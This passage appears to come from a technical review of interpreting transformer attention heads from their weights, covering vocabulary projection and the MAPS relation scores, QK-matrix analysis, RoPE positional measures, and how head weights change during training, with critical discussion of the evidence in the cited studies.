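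A list of output tokens doesn't show which inputs lead to them, however. Both heads in the example have singular values of 2 and 1. In both, the first direction has "France" and "Paris" at one end and "Egypt" and "Cairo" at the other, while the second separates countries from capitals. The heads differ only in whether the second component keeps or flips the sign of its input. The output lists can't show this, because $u_j$ and $v_j$ can always switch signs together. Elhelo and Geva make the same criticism of the method. The directions are also unstable when two singular values are close, because a tiny change in the weights can then mix them.

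*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies this approach, without any data, to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It treats one singular vector of each component as the direction the head reads from and the other as the direction it writes to. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) takes the top three singular vectors from each head's query, key, value and output matrices and treats the two signs of each as separate features, which gives 12,288 features for a model with 512 heads. To label them, however, it scans 5 million tokens of text and has a language model explain each feature from the 16 examples that activate it most. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) argues that training aligns singular vectors with meaningful features under some conditions, though it concerns attention scores rather than outputs.

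### Relation scores and MAPS

Another way to summarise the table is to decide in advance which token pairs to look up. Elhelo and Geva built this into a system called MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS). For a relation R, such as country to capital, they collect a set $D_R$ of pairs (s, t), such as (France, Paris). If $m_s$ is the column of M for token s, the relation score is the share of pairs for which t is among the k highest entries in that column:

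$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[t \in \mathrm{top}_k(m_s)\right]$$

With k = 1, the country-to-capital head in the example scores 1 on that relation and the copying head scores 0. To find a head that suppresses capitals, the method looks for t among the highest entries of $-m_s$ instead.

The experiments covered 20 relations and six models: Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 XL. The relations range from a word's first letter to its French translation. For most models, k was 1 for copying and 10 for the other relations. For the Llama models, k was 3 for copying and 25 for the others, because their larger vocabularies have more tokens for each concept.

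A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%, which is a low threshold. GPT-2 XL's list of countries and capitals has 43 pairs, so seven correct pairs are enough. To check that heads don't pass by chance, Elhelo and Geva generated one random matrix per head, matching the average and spread of the entries in the real OV matrices of that head's layer. Of the 1,200 random matrices for GPT-2 XL, 5 passed for some relation, compared with 250 of the trained heads. No random matrix passed in the other five models.

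The control rules out pure chance, but a head could also score well on a relation because it copies its input. Unlike a random matrix, a copying head preserves its input, so it also promotes tokens with similar vectors. In the example, "Paris" comes second when the copying head attends to "France", so with k = 2 this head would get a perfect score for country to capital. Real vocabularies are far larger, but a head that only copies years could easily have 1959 among its top ten tokens for 1958. Elhelo and Geva found that many name-copying heads in GPT-2 medium also qualified as country-to-capital, country-to-language and next-year heads. Some of this overlap may be a side effect of copying. Using trained copying heads as a control, or the same k for every relation, would help to show how much.

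Most of the heads that passed were in the middle and upper layers. Of the classified heads, between 11% (in the two Llama models) and 38% (in GPT-2 XL) passed for relations from several of the four categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation). Between 20% and 36% implemented at least one suppression relation. In the Llama models, heads in the same group often implemented the same relations or the corresponding suppression relations. This makes sense because grouped-query attention gives these heads the same value matrix, so their OV matrices can differ only through their output matrices.

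### Testing MAPS against head outputs

To find out whether the scores predict behaviour, Elhelo and Geva gave the models prompts such as "This is a document about England". They took each head's output at the last token, multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, and checked whether "London" was among the top k tokens. Repeating this for every pair gives a behavioural version of the relation score, which they correlated with the original across all heads. They did this once with normal attention and once with each head forced to attend only to the last token. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1 8B:

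| Relation | Correlation, forced attention | Correlation, normal attention | Highest relation score of any head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Word to antonym | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| Word to first letter | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Word to homophone | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Product to company | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
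| Occupation to workplace | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Most of the correlations are high, but the two conditions test different things. With forced attention, the head's output is its OV matrix applied to the actual residual stream, so the correlation tests only whether the embedding was a good enough substitute for that vector. It mostly was, even in layers far from the start. Normal attention is a harder test because the head may attend elsewhere, and in some models the correlations are much lower. For copying in Pythia 6.9B, the correlation falls from 0.88 with forced attention to 0.45 with normal attention.

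Elhelo and Geva point out that some weak correlations belong to relations that no head implements well. This fits the last two rows of the table, where the highest scores are only 0.18 and 0.10. It can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation for homophones is high even though the best head scores just 0.08. For last letters, Elhelo and Geva suggest that what heads do depends on the context.

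The scores also carried over to words that the model splits into several tokens, which can't appear in the table as single entries. Across three models and 11 relations, correlations for these words were similar to or higher than those for single tokens in 53 of 64 comparisons. In the rest, they were at most 0.13 lower.

### Removing the heads that MAPS finds

A head can promote the right token without mattering to the model, so Elhelo and Geva also ran ablations. For each of 13 relations, they set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position of the prompt, where the model has to produce the answer. They compared this with removing the same number of random heads, and with the effect of removing the relation's heads on other tasks. These are some of the accuracies for Pythia 12B:

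| Relation | Heads removed | Before | After | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| Year to next year | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| Name copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.92 |
| Adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.63 |
| Noun to pronoun | 105 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.90 → 0.88 |
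| Copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.88 |

The model's accuracy on capitals fell from nearly perfect to zero, while its performance on the control tasks didn't change. For each of the ten relations that Elhelo and Geva tested in this model, accuracy fell by at least 32% of its original value, compared with at most 13% for random heads.

This is good evidence that the ranking picks out heads the model needs for the task. It is weaker evidence for the 15% threshold, because the experiment also removed many heads below it. In Pythia 12B, only 31 heads pass the threshold for country to capital, but the ablation removed 75. The control tasks were limited to relations that share less than 15% of their heads with the one under test, so they don't measure how much the removal damages closely related abilities. The random heads came from anywhere in the model, while the relation heads are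 mostly in the middle and upper layers. Random heads from the same layers would be a stricter comparison.

The effects in the Llama models were often smaller. Removing 154 heads from the 70-billion-parameter model left its accuracy on pronouns at 0.98. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing 54 heads for English to Spanish slightly raised its translation score, from 0.94 to 0.97. Perhaps other heads or the MLPs can do the same work. In these cases the weights show that the heads have an ability the model doesn't depend on for that prompt.

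### Finding functions without a list

Relation scores can only find relations that someone thought to test. For a more open search, Elhelo and Geva first ask which tokens a head responds to most strongly. Simply taking the largest entries in M would favour tokens whose vectors happen to be long, and the entries might all come from a single column. They use a saliency ratio instead, which measures how much the OV matrix stretches or shrinks a token's vector:

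$$\sigma_s = \frac{\|W_{OV} e_s\|}{\|e_s\|}$$

For each head, they take the 30 tokens with the highest ratios and list each token's five top-scoring outputs. They give this list to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and ask it to describe a pattern or say there is none.

GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers but only 20–60% in the early and last layers. One head in Pythia 6.9B maps periods of time to longer ones, such as weeks to months, months to years and years to decades. Another connects historical figures with dates, such as Roosevelt with 1943. A head in GPT-2 XL maps science-fiction terms to other terms from the same fictional universe. None of these relations was in the original list of 20.

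Five graduate students checked the descriptions for 272 of the heads. In 80% of cases, they agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern existed. In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students couldn't see. If those rates hold for all the heads, only about 47% have a visible pattern, rather than 62%. However, the students used a fairly strict rule, counting a pattern only if it appeared in at least 20 of the 30 lines. When the students saw a pattern, GPT-4o also found one 95% of the time, and they rated fewer than 2% of its descriptions as poor.

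The students judged only whether a description fitted the list. Elhelo and Geva ran no ablations to test whether the model uses these patterns.

### The extra heads in GPT-2 small

MAPS's results for GPT-2 small can be compared directly with the IOI circuit. MAPS correctly classified all three main name-movers as name-copying heads and both suppression heads as suppressing names. Elhelo and Geva report 25 further heads with similar operations that earlier work hadn't recognised. Their more detailed count lists 21 additional name-copying heads, of which 6 were already known as backup name-movers and 15 are new to the circuit. MAPS missed one backup name-mover and one backup suppression head.

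The new heads could be overlooked name-movers, or they could be able to copy names without the model ever using them to do so. Elhelo and Geva forced the heads to attend to the name and found that the heads' outputs had a correlation of 0.94 with the scores, so the heads can copy names. But this doesn't show whether they would ever attend to a name without being forced to.

At least one head missing from the IOI circuit, L8H11, does copy names. Based on its weights, it should copy 88% of the test names. It copied only 23% when the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, but 92% when the prompt gave examples of names being repeated. The head had been missing from the circuit because the IOI task doesn't bring out its copying.

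We can't yet assume the same of the other 14. Elhelo and Geva expect that suitable prompts exist for them too, but they haven't found any, and they didn't ablate these heads. For now, L8H11 is an overlooked name-copier, and the others are heads that would copy names if they attended to them. Even L8H11 may not be fully specialised, because a head can write the right name when the model would have produced it anyway.

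### Copy suppression

For the suppression heads L10H7 and L11H10, the weights gave a better description than some of the behavioural evidence. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al.) argues that L10H7 generally reduces copying from the context. The diagonal of such a head's vocabulary projection is mostly negative.

Ortu and colleagues had interpreted the same heads differently. They gave the model false statements, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, then had it complete the same sentences. Both heads favoured the true answer over the false one, so Ortu and colleagues called them factual recall heads and suggested that the heads work by suppressing false answers.

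The vocabulary projection gives little reason to expect this. A token's column in M is the same whether the sentence containing it is true or false, so a head that suppresses "Indonesian" after a false statement should also suppress "English" after a true one. But the residual stream at that position could carry information about whether the statement is true, so the question needed a behavioural test.

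Campregher and colleagues tested whether these heads favour facts by putting true statements in the prompt. They changed how strongly the heads attended to the stated answer, and found that strengthening this attention could also suppress correct answers. The heads suppress copying in general, and seem to favour facts only when the statement they could copy is false. The effect also varied between subject areas, more so in the larger of the two models tested, so results for one kind of fact may not apply to others.

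### Successor heads

A successor head maps a token in an ordered sequence to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "1958" to "1959". *Successor Heads* (Gould et al., 2024) used vocabulary projection to look for this relation in every head of several language models. The method included passing the embeddings through the first MLP.

The next-year relation in MAPS is a narrow version of the same function, and it does well on every check. For every year on the list, the best head in Pythia 12B has the following year among its top ten tokens. The scores correlate with head outputs at 0.90 under forced attention and 0.78 under normal attention. Removing the top-scoring heads reduced accuracy to zero in all three models where Elhelo and Geva tested this, while removing random heads changed accuracy by at most 0.05.

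The evidence that these heads do nothing else is less consistent. Removing them barely affected the control tasks in Pythia 12B. But in GPT-2 XL, accuracy on the one control task fell from 0.71 to 0.45, so some of those heads, or the lower-scoring ones removed with them, also have other functions.

### Functions that tokens can't describe

Vocabulary projection assumes that what a head reads and writes makes sense in terms of tokens. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, names the equivalent assumption as the main limitation of projecting a model's inner states onto the vocabulary. The assumption is least plausible in early layers, where heads often prepare information for later layers rather than for the unembedding. The low share of patterns that GPT-4o found in early layers is consistent with this, but doesn't mean that those heads have no function.

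MAPS also reduces every function to a pair of single tokens. Elhelo and Geva expect it to miss idioms and functions that depend on position. MAPS leaves out the bias terms too, and the constant vector from the value bias can change which tokens are in the top ten.

Reading an OV matrix through token logits can miss what a previous-token head does, because the head's output feeds an induction head's keys and needn't raise any particular token's logit. The matrix may still contain useful structure. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examined a layer in which most heads seem to contribute at least weakly to previous-token behaviour. It compared the heads' value and output matrices, weighting directions by how much they are used on real data. The heads appeared to read from distinct parts of the residual stream and write to slightly less distinct ones, which would let them split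 the previous-token behaviour, with each carrying different information. The effects were very weak, and finding them required data as well as weights.

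## Reading where a head attends from its QK matrix

Vocabulary projection gives each token a fixed column of effects on the logits, which the head scales by its attention to that token. The QK matrix has no equally simple reading because it takes two inputs, the vector at the attending position and the vector at the attended one, and the score it produces means little until softmax compares it with the scores of the other tokens in the text. GPT-2 small divides scores by 8 before softmax, so a token with a score of 40 gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much attention as one with a score of 24. If the text also contains a token with a score of 80, the first token's share falls below 1%. All three scores can be computed from the weights, but the weights don't determine which tokens will appear together in a text.

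Where a head attends also depends on position, which reaches the head through the residual stream in GPT-2 and through RoPE in many newer models. The QK matrix is still the right place to start because, unlike $W_Q$ and $W_K$, it doesn't depend on the arbitrary coordinates inside the head.

### Scores for pairs of tokens

If the residual stream at each position still held only a token's embedding, the scores for all pairs of tokens would be

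$$W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$$

with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it might attend to. Since softmax ignores a constant shift, only differences within a row matter. It therefore makes more sense to rank the entries of one row than to look for the largest entries in the whole table.

McCormick's blog post *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections* tried this on the first four layers of BERT. For one head in the first layer, the top matches for "dog" included "hot", "watch", "guard", "guide" and "hound", and those for "drive" included "disk", "flash" and "wheel". These words form compounds or phrases with the input word, so the head may attend to context that settles the word's meaning. But the same head's matches for "cat" and "wolf" were mostly word fragments and unrelated words. For many other heads, the best matches were BERT's special markers, such as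 those for the start of a text or a hidden word. McCormick picked out the clear cases by skimming the results, and ranked tokens by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of their vectors, although length affects attention. The lists show that some rows are readable, but they don't show how many are, or whether the head behaves that way on real text.

In deeper layers, the token at a position can be a poor guide to what a head compares. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, gave GPT-2 large a prompt that labelled "love" and "like" as "bar" and "eight" and "two" as "foo", then asked for the label of "one". In one head of layer 22, the key vector at the first "bar" corresponded to words such as "love", "kisses" and "charms", presumably because earlier layers had moved information about the labelled word to the label's position. A table of token pairs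 would include "bar" but would not show that the head might be matching on love.

Yu and Ananiadou could see this because they used query and key vectors from actual prompts. They also found that setting to zero the six heads that promoted the correct label lowered average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4% in tests on Llama-7B and GPT-J. They hypothesise that the QK matrices of these heads measure the similarity between the new example and the labelled ones, but the evidence for this comes from activations and interventions, not from the weights alone.

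### Tokens and positions in GPT-2 small's first layer

The first layer avoids this problem because its input is known exactly. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) uses this to separate the effects of tokens and positions in GPT-2 small. The paper studies how the model rejoins words that its tokenizer has split, such as "sapiens", which becomes "sap" and "iens".

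Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token at position i and $p_i$ the learned vector for the position itself. After folding the rest of layer normalisation into the weights, the head's input is

$$x_i = \frac{e_i + p_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the entries of $e_i + p_i$. With $b = W_K^T b_Q$ for the effect of the query bias, the score before scaling splits into six terms:

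$$\frac{e_i^T W_{QK} e_j + p_i^T W_{QK} p_j + p_i^T W_{QK} e_j + e_i^T W_{QK} p_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b^T e_j + b^T p_j}{\sigma_j}$$

The term with two e's compares tokens, the term with two p's compares positions, and the next two are mixed, comparing a token with a position. The last two terms draw attention to a token or position whatever the query is. Kamoda and colleagues ran the model on text, removed each term in turn and found that removing the mixed terms changed the attention patterns least.

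For L0H7, the token comparison picks out tokens that complete a word or name. With "iens" as the attending token, "sap" and "Al" (as in "Aliens") score highest of all 50,257 tokens. With "Jackson", the top five include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". To test this across the vocabulary, Kamoda and colleagues ranked every possible earlier token by its score, computed from the weights alone, and compared the ranking with how often each pair occurs in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, L0H7 averaged 0.88, L0H11 0.81 and L0H6 0.79. These heads tend to give higher scores to tokens that often come just before the current one.

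L0H1, by contrast, has its strongest token comparison when the two tokens are identical, and it scored only 0.40 on the word-pair test. Wang and colleagues had labelled it a duplicate-token head from its attention patterns, without checking whether its QK matrix matches identical tokens. The analysis of the first layer shows that it does, which supports the label. L0H5, which Yamagiwa and colleagues found to have the highest duplicate-token score, scored lowest on the word-pair test, at 0.29.

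In L0H7, the query bias favours rare tokens. The term $b^T e_j / \sigma_j$ has a rank correlation of −0.68 with how common a token is, compared with a weaker −0.31 in L0H1. In this respect, L0H7 resembles the first-layer rare-word heads that Voita and colleagues found in translation models.

Two of the terms depend only on position. The one from the bias rises steadily with j, which favours nearby tokens because GPT-2 can't attend to later ones. The other compares positions and follows a wave that also favours nearby tokens. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and applied softmax, the wave almost disappeared and attention concentrated on the last few positions.

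They then compared this prediction with average attention patterns on OpenWebText at position 500. It fitted L0H7 well but not L0H1. They attribute the poor fit to the token comparison, whose scores in L0H1 range from about −50 to 100, while the position scores range only from about −40 to 0. A head whose weights strongly favour nearby positions may therefore not attend mainly by position, because a larger preference for certain tokens can override that one.

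Layer normalisation affects the first token in the text differently from the rest. The vector for position 0 has an unusually large variance, so dividing by $\sigma_0$ shrinks its position score. Because that score is negative, shrinking it brings it closer to zero, above the scores of many other tokens. The head can then attend to the first token by default. In long texts, the scores of nearby tokens can grow high enough that this advantage no longer matters.

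The six-term split works only in the first layer of models that add position vectors to the token embeddings. It also only partly explains heads that join split words. Such a head should stop joining tokens when the current token is already a whole word, but Kamoda and colleagues didn't find a mechanism for that.

### Rotation frequencies under RoPE

Under RoPE, the effect of position can be split up by rotation speed. Let $W_{Q,k}$ and $W_{K,k}$ be the two rows of each matrix that belong to the k-th pair of coordinates, and $\omega_k$ the angle by which that pair turns per token. The matrix that gives the score at distance n is then a sum over pairs:

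$$W_Q^T R_n W_K = \sum_k W_{Q,k}^T\, R(n\omega_k)\, W_{K,k}$$

where R(φ) is a rotation by the angle φ. The speeds follow the rule $\omega_k = \theta^{-2k/d_{head}}$. With θ = 10,000 and d_head = 64, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and completes a circle in just over 6 tokens. The slowest turns by 0.00013 radians per token, or about 31 degrees over 4,096 tokens.

The size of each pair's matrix $W_{Q,k}^T W_{K,k}$ shows how much of the head's capacity lies at each speed, which limits what the head can do. Slow pairs can't single out the previous token, because they give almost the same score at distances 1 and 2. A single fast pair isn't enough either, because its contribution might vary as cos(n − 1), which peaks at distance 1 but returns to 0.96 at distance 7. A previous-token head therefore needs several speeds, including fast ones. An induction head has to recognise a match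 at any distance, so slow pairs suit it better.

Bento condenses this into a single number for each head:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{n \in D} \frac{\| W_Q^T (R_n - I) W_K \|_F^2}{\| W_Q^T W_K \|_F^2}$$

The numerator measures how much the matrix at distance n differs from the one at distance zero. D contains the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the model's context length, so it covers fast and slow pairs about equally. The changes of coordinates that RoPE allows inside a head don't change ρ. If ρ is zero, the head's scores don't depend on distance for any input at the sampled distances.

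For a head that uses a single pair whose two rows of $W_Q$ are perpendicular and equally long, the fraction in the formula is $4\sin^2(n\omega/2)$. If the pair turns by 1 radian per token, the values at distances 1, 2 and 4 are 0.92, 2.83 and 3.31, so ρ over those distances is 2.35. At 0.001 radians per token, ρ is 0.000007.

ρ measures how much a head could respond to position. A high ρ doesn't prove that the head is positional, because the head may rarely or never use this capacity on real inputs. ρ also doesn't show which distances the head prefers, so one has to look at the separate pairs to find them.

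### Does ρ predict specialisation?

Bento compared ρ with one behavioural measure, the induction score, which shows how strongly a head follows the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. The four models all use RoPE and have no bias terms:

| Model | Rank correlation of ρ with induction score | Ten strongest induction heads are all within |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
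| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The correlations are fairly strong, go the same way in all four models, and fit the idea that induction heads match content regardless of distance. But a low ρ only narrows the search for induction heads. The lowest 7% of TinyLlama's 704 heads is about 49 heads, and the lowest 30% of Mistral-7B's 1,024 is about 307. Heads that match content for some other purpose, such as duplicate-token heads, might well have a low ρ too. Bento accepts that a low ρ isn't sufficient for induction.

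Bento reports no other predictor to compare with ρ. Induction heads tend to occur at certain depths, so a baseline using only the layer number would show how much ρ adds. Another useful baseline would be the eigenvalue test that Elhage and colleagues used to check whether a head matches identical tokens. The paper also doesn't include previous-token heads, which would have been a natural second label because they ought to have a high ρ.

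The paper also has no ablations. The closest thing to a causal test involves YaRN, a method that changes the rotation speeds so that a model can handle longer texts. Bento applied it to every head of Mistral-7B, then only to the half with the highest ρ:

| | Perplexity at 512 tokens | Perplexity at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 7.63 | 5.44 |
| YaRN on all heads | 19.37 | 162.96 |
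| YaRN on the half with the highest ρ | 12.92 | 130.34 |

Changing half the heads did less damage than changing all of them, but that would probably be true of almost any half. If ρ measures reliance on position, changing the high-ρ half should do more damage than changing the low-ρ half, but Bento didn't test the low-ρ half or a random half. Both text lengths were also within the model's normal range, where it doesn't need YaRN.

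The evidence therefore doesn't support the title, which refers to head specialisation in general. Bento has shown, in a short workshop paper, that ρ, a number computed from the weights, correlates with one behaviour, induction, in four models. That is still useful, because one could use ρ to decide which heads to test first for induction.

### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts

Other summaries ignore tokens and positions and look only at the shape of the QK matrix. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part N:

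$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(W_{QK} + W_{QK}^T), \qquad N = \tfrac{1}{2}(W_{QK} - W_{QK}^T)$$

$W_{QK}$ is the sum of a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part N. Their squared Frobenius norms add up to that of $W_{QK}$, so each part accounts for a definite share of the total. Swapping which of two vectors attends to the other leaves the score from S unchanged but flips the sign of the score from N. N also gives any vector a score of zero with itself, so only S lets a head match identical vectors. A head that gives "iens" a high score for attending to "sap", but not the reverse, needs N as well.

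Take two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), in a model where each can attend to the other, and leave out the scaling of scores. Let

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ -3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A's scores are 0 for itself and 4 for B, so it gives B 98% of its attention. B's scores are −2 for A and 0 for itself, so it gives A only 12%. The symmetric part has a squared norm of 2 and the antisymmetric part 18, so they make up 10% and 90% of the total.

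But the attention pattern doesn't fix these shares. Adding 2 to both of B's scores gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

which produces exactly the same attention. The squared norms are now 12 and 8, so the symmetric share has gone from 10% to 60%.

The singular values have the same problem. They are 4 and 2 for the original matrix but 4.47 and 0 for the shifted one. The matrix with 4 and 2 on its diagonal also has singular values of 4 and 2, but it makes each token attend mainly to itself.

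Spectra take little compute to calculate, even for very large models, and informal experiments have sorted the heads of Qwen3 models into six clusters by the shape of their spectra. But the number six was chosen to make the plots readable, and the experiments didn't compare the clusters with what the heads do. Clustering software returns as many clusters as the user asks for, so these six aren't yet evidence of different kinds of head.

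### Encoders and decoders

There is better evidence that symmetry reflects how a model was trained. In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) compared encoders such as BERT, which learn to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, with decoders such as GPT-2. They measured symmetry by subtracting the squared norm of N from that of S and dividing by the sum of the two. Their published formula also multiplies the result by 2, which doesn't fit their stated range of −1 to 1, so their scores can be used to rank models but not to calculate the shares of S and N.

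They also measured what they call directionality, by comparing the total length of unusually long rows with that of unusually long columns. A negative score means that long columns dominate. A long column means that one coordinate of the attended token's vector has a large effect on the scores. These are the median scores across layers for some of the models:

| Model | Type | Symmetry | Directionality |
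|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | encoder | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| BERT-base | encoder | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | encoder | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| ModernBERT-base | encoder | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | decoder | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Llama 2 7B | decoder | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| Llama 2 70B | decoder | 0.02 | −0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | decoder | 0.00 | −0.58 |

The encoders are much more symmetric, except for ModernBERT, which uses RoPE and scores about the same as GPT-2. Part of the difference between models may come from their architecture, since Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B use grouped-query attention and Llama 2 7B doesn't.

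Directionality separates encoders from decoders less well. BERT-tiny, an encoder, has a stronger column bias than any decoder that Saponati and colleagues list, and two entries for Llama 3 8B differ widely (−0.65 and 0.01). Directionality also depends on the coordinates of the residual stream, because rotating the stream changes the lengths of the matrix's rows and columns. Rotation does not change the symmetric and antisymmetric shares.

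The gradient explains the symmetry. When token j helps to predict token i, training adds a multiple of $x_i x_j^T$ to the QK matrix. If i also helps to predict j, training adds a multiple of $x_j x_i^T$ too, and if the two multiples are similar, the sum is nearly symmetric. In a decoder, only the earlier token helps to predict the later one. Encoders don't fit the argument perfectly, because they usually predict only 15–30% of the tokens in a text. Saponati and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of the updates come in pairs where each token helps to predict the other.

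To rule out differences in architecture, they trained the same 12-layer model both ways on three datasets. The encoder versions became more symmetric every time. They also tried starting encoders with $W_K = W_Q$, which makes each QK matrix symmetric at the start. With this initialization, the 12-layer encoder reached the ordinary model's final loss in 20% fewer epochs on Wikipedia and 35% fewer on a larger web dataset, but it was no faster on a small set of online comments.

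These results concern whole layers, because Saponati and colleagues analyse the sum of the QK matrices of all the heads in a layer, the same kind of sum that Cordonnier and colleagues used. If one head has the matrix from the two-token example and another has its transpose, their sum is perfectly symmetric, even though each head's matrix is 90% antisymmetric. The split is just as easy to compute for one head, but Saponati and colleagues didn't compare it with any head's known function. A test on the labelled heads of GPT-2 small would show whether duplicate-token heads are more symmetric than the rest.

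## How heads' weights change during training

Most of the comparisons so far used finished models. Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use these to follow a head from its random initial weights and see when it began to differ from its neighbours. It is harder to tell from the weights whether the difference is useful.

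### Comparing a head with its earlier self

Write $W_{QK}(t)$ for a head's QK matrix after t training steps. The relative change since an earlier step s is

$$\frac{\|W_{QK}(t) - W_{QK}(s)\|_F}{\|W_{QK}(s)\|_F}$$

and the same formula works for the OV matrix. The entrywise cosine between the two matrices ignores growth in size and responds only to a change in direction. The Projection Kernel, applied to a head's own subspaces at two steps, shows whether the head has begun to read from or write to a different part of the residual stream. These measures can disagree, as a few possible changes to an OV matrix show:

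| What happens to the OV matrix | Relative change | Cosine | Output subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doubles in size | 1 | 1 | same |
| It turns into its negative | 2 | −1 | same |
| It moves to a perpendicular subspace and keeps its size | 1.41 | 0 | entirely different |

One can also compare two heads at each checkpoint by taking the cosine between their QK matrices. Before training, the cosine is close to zero because the matrices are random and large. It may rise while both heads learn the same broad statistics of the text, then fall as they specialise in different things.

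A head inherits its internal coordinates from the previous checkpoint, but they can drift during a training run, so comparing $W_Q$ with its own earlier value can mislead. AdamW can cause this drift because it scales each entry's update according to the size of that entry's recent gradients, which depends on the coordinates. It also applies weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Suppose a head with d_head = 1 has $W_Q$ = (4, 0) and $W_K$ = (0, 1). The pair (2, 0) and (0, 2) has the same product but a smaller sum of squares, 8 instead of 17, so weight decay favours it. Training could therefore halve $W_Q$ and double $W_K$ without changing the head.

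Even a head's QK and OV products can change when its function doesn't. If the coordinates of the whole residual stream rotate during training, all of these products change with them. Vocabulary projections avoid this problem, as long as the embeddings and the head come from the same checkpoint.

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracked the raw matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ in a 12-layer model, measuring their size and the cosine between successive checkpoints. These statistics were nearly identical across layers early in training and diverged later, which the paper interprets as progressive specialisation of the attention mechanisms. But the measurements describe whole layers, so they can't show whether heads within a layer diverge, and one layer's weights can grow faster than another's without any head specialising.

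Trends from early training may not last, either. *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* (2026) measured how many dimensions heads' queries and keys effectively use. In small character-level models, the number for queries grew steadily relative to the number for keys. Checkpoints from nearly all of GPT-2 small's training showed that this growth was only an early phase.

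### What the first training steps write into the weights

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives what the matrices should look like early in training. The theory covers a simplified transformer with one head per layer, a separate coordinate for each token in the vocabulary, and no MLPs. All its weights start at or near zero.

Suppose they start at exactly zero. In the first step of gradient descent, only the unembedding matrix changes, because nothing the attention layers write can affect the logits yet. It moves towards a table $\bar{B}$ of how often each token follows each other token. In the second step the OV matrices start to change too. They combine $\bar{B}$ with a table $\bar{\Phi}$ of which tokens tend to appear earlier in the text than which others. The QK matrices can't change before the third step, since it makes no difference where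 a head attends while its OV matrix is zero. After s steps with learning rate η, the weights are approximately

$$W_U \approx s\eta\, \bar{B}^T, \qquad W_{OV} \approx \binom{s}{2} \eta^2\, \bar{B}\bar{\Phi}, \qquad W_{QK} \approx \left(3\binom{s}{4} + 2\binom{s}{3}\right) \eta^4\, \bar{Q}$$

The matrix $\bar{Q}$ gives a high score for attending from one token to another if the attended token helps predict what comes next. After five steps at a learning rate of 0.005, the multipliers in front of the three tables are 0.025, 0.00025 and about 0.00000002, so the QK matrix has grown far less than the others.

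Im and colleagues checked these formulas on a three-layer model of the same kind, trained on simple children's stories. At a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between predicted and learned weights never fell below 0.998. At ten times that rate, every matrix still had a cosine similarity above 0.7 after 100 passes through the data.

They also deleted the predicted part of each matrix and measured the loss. Deleting it from one layer's OV matrix raised the loss from 5.349 to between 6.19 and 6.53, but deleting it from a QK matrix raised it to 5.361 at most. The QK matrices had learned a meaningful table of token associations, but the model hardly depended on it.

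### When the heads of Pythia-1.4B diverge

Im and colleagues then looked for the same patterns in Pythia-1.4B, which has public checkpoints, 24 layers and 16 heads per layer. They ran each token through the model on its own and recorded the vector that reached layer l. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $E_l$, each head's scores for all pairs of tokens are

$$M_h = E_l^T W_{QK}^h E_l$$

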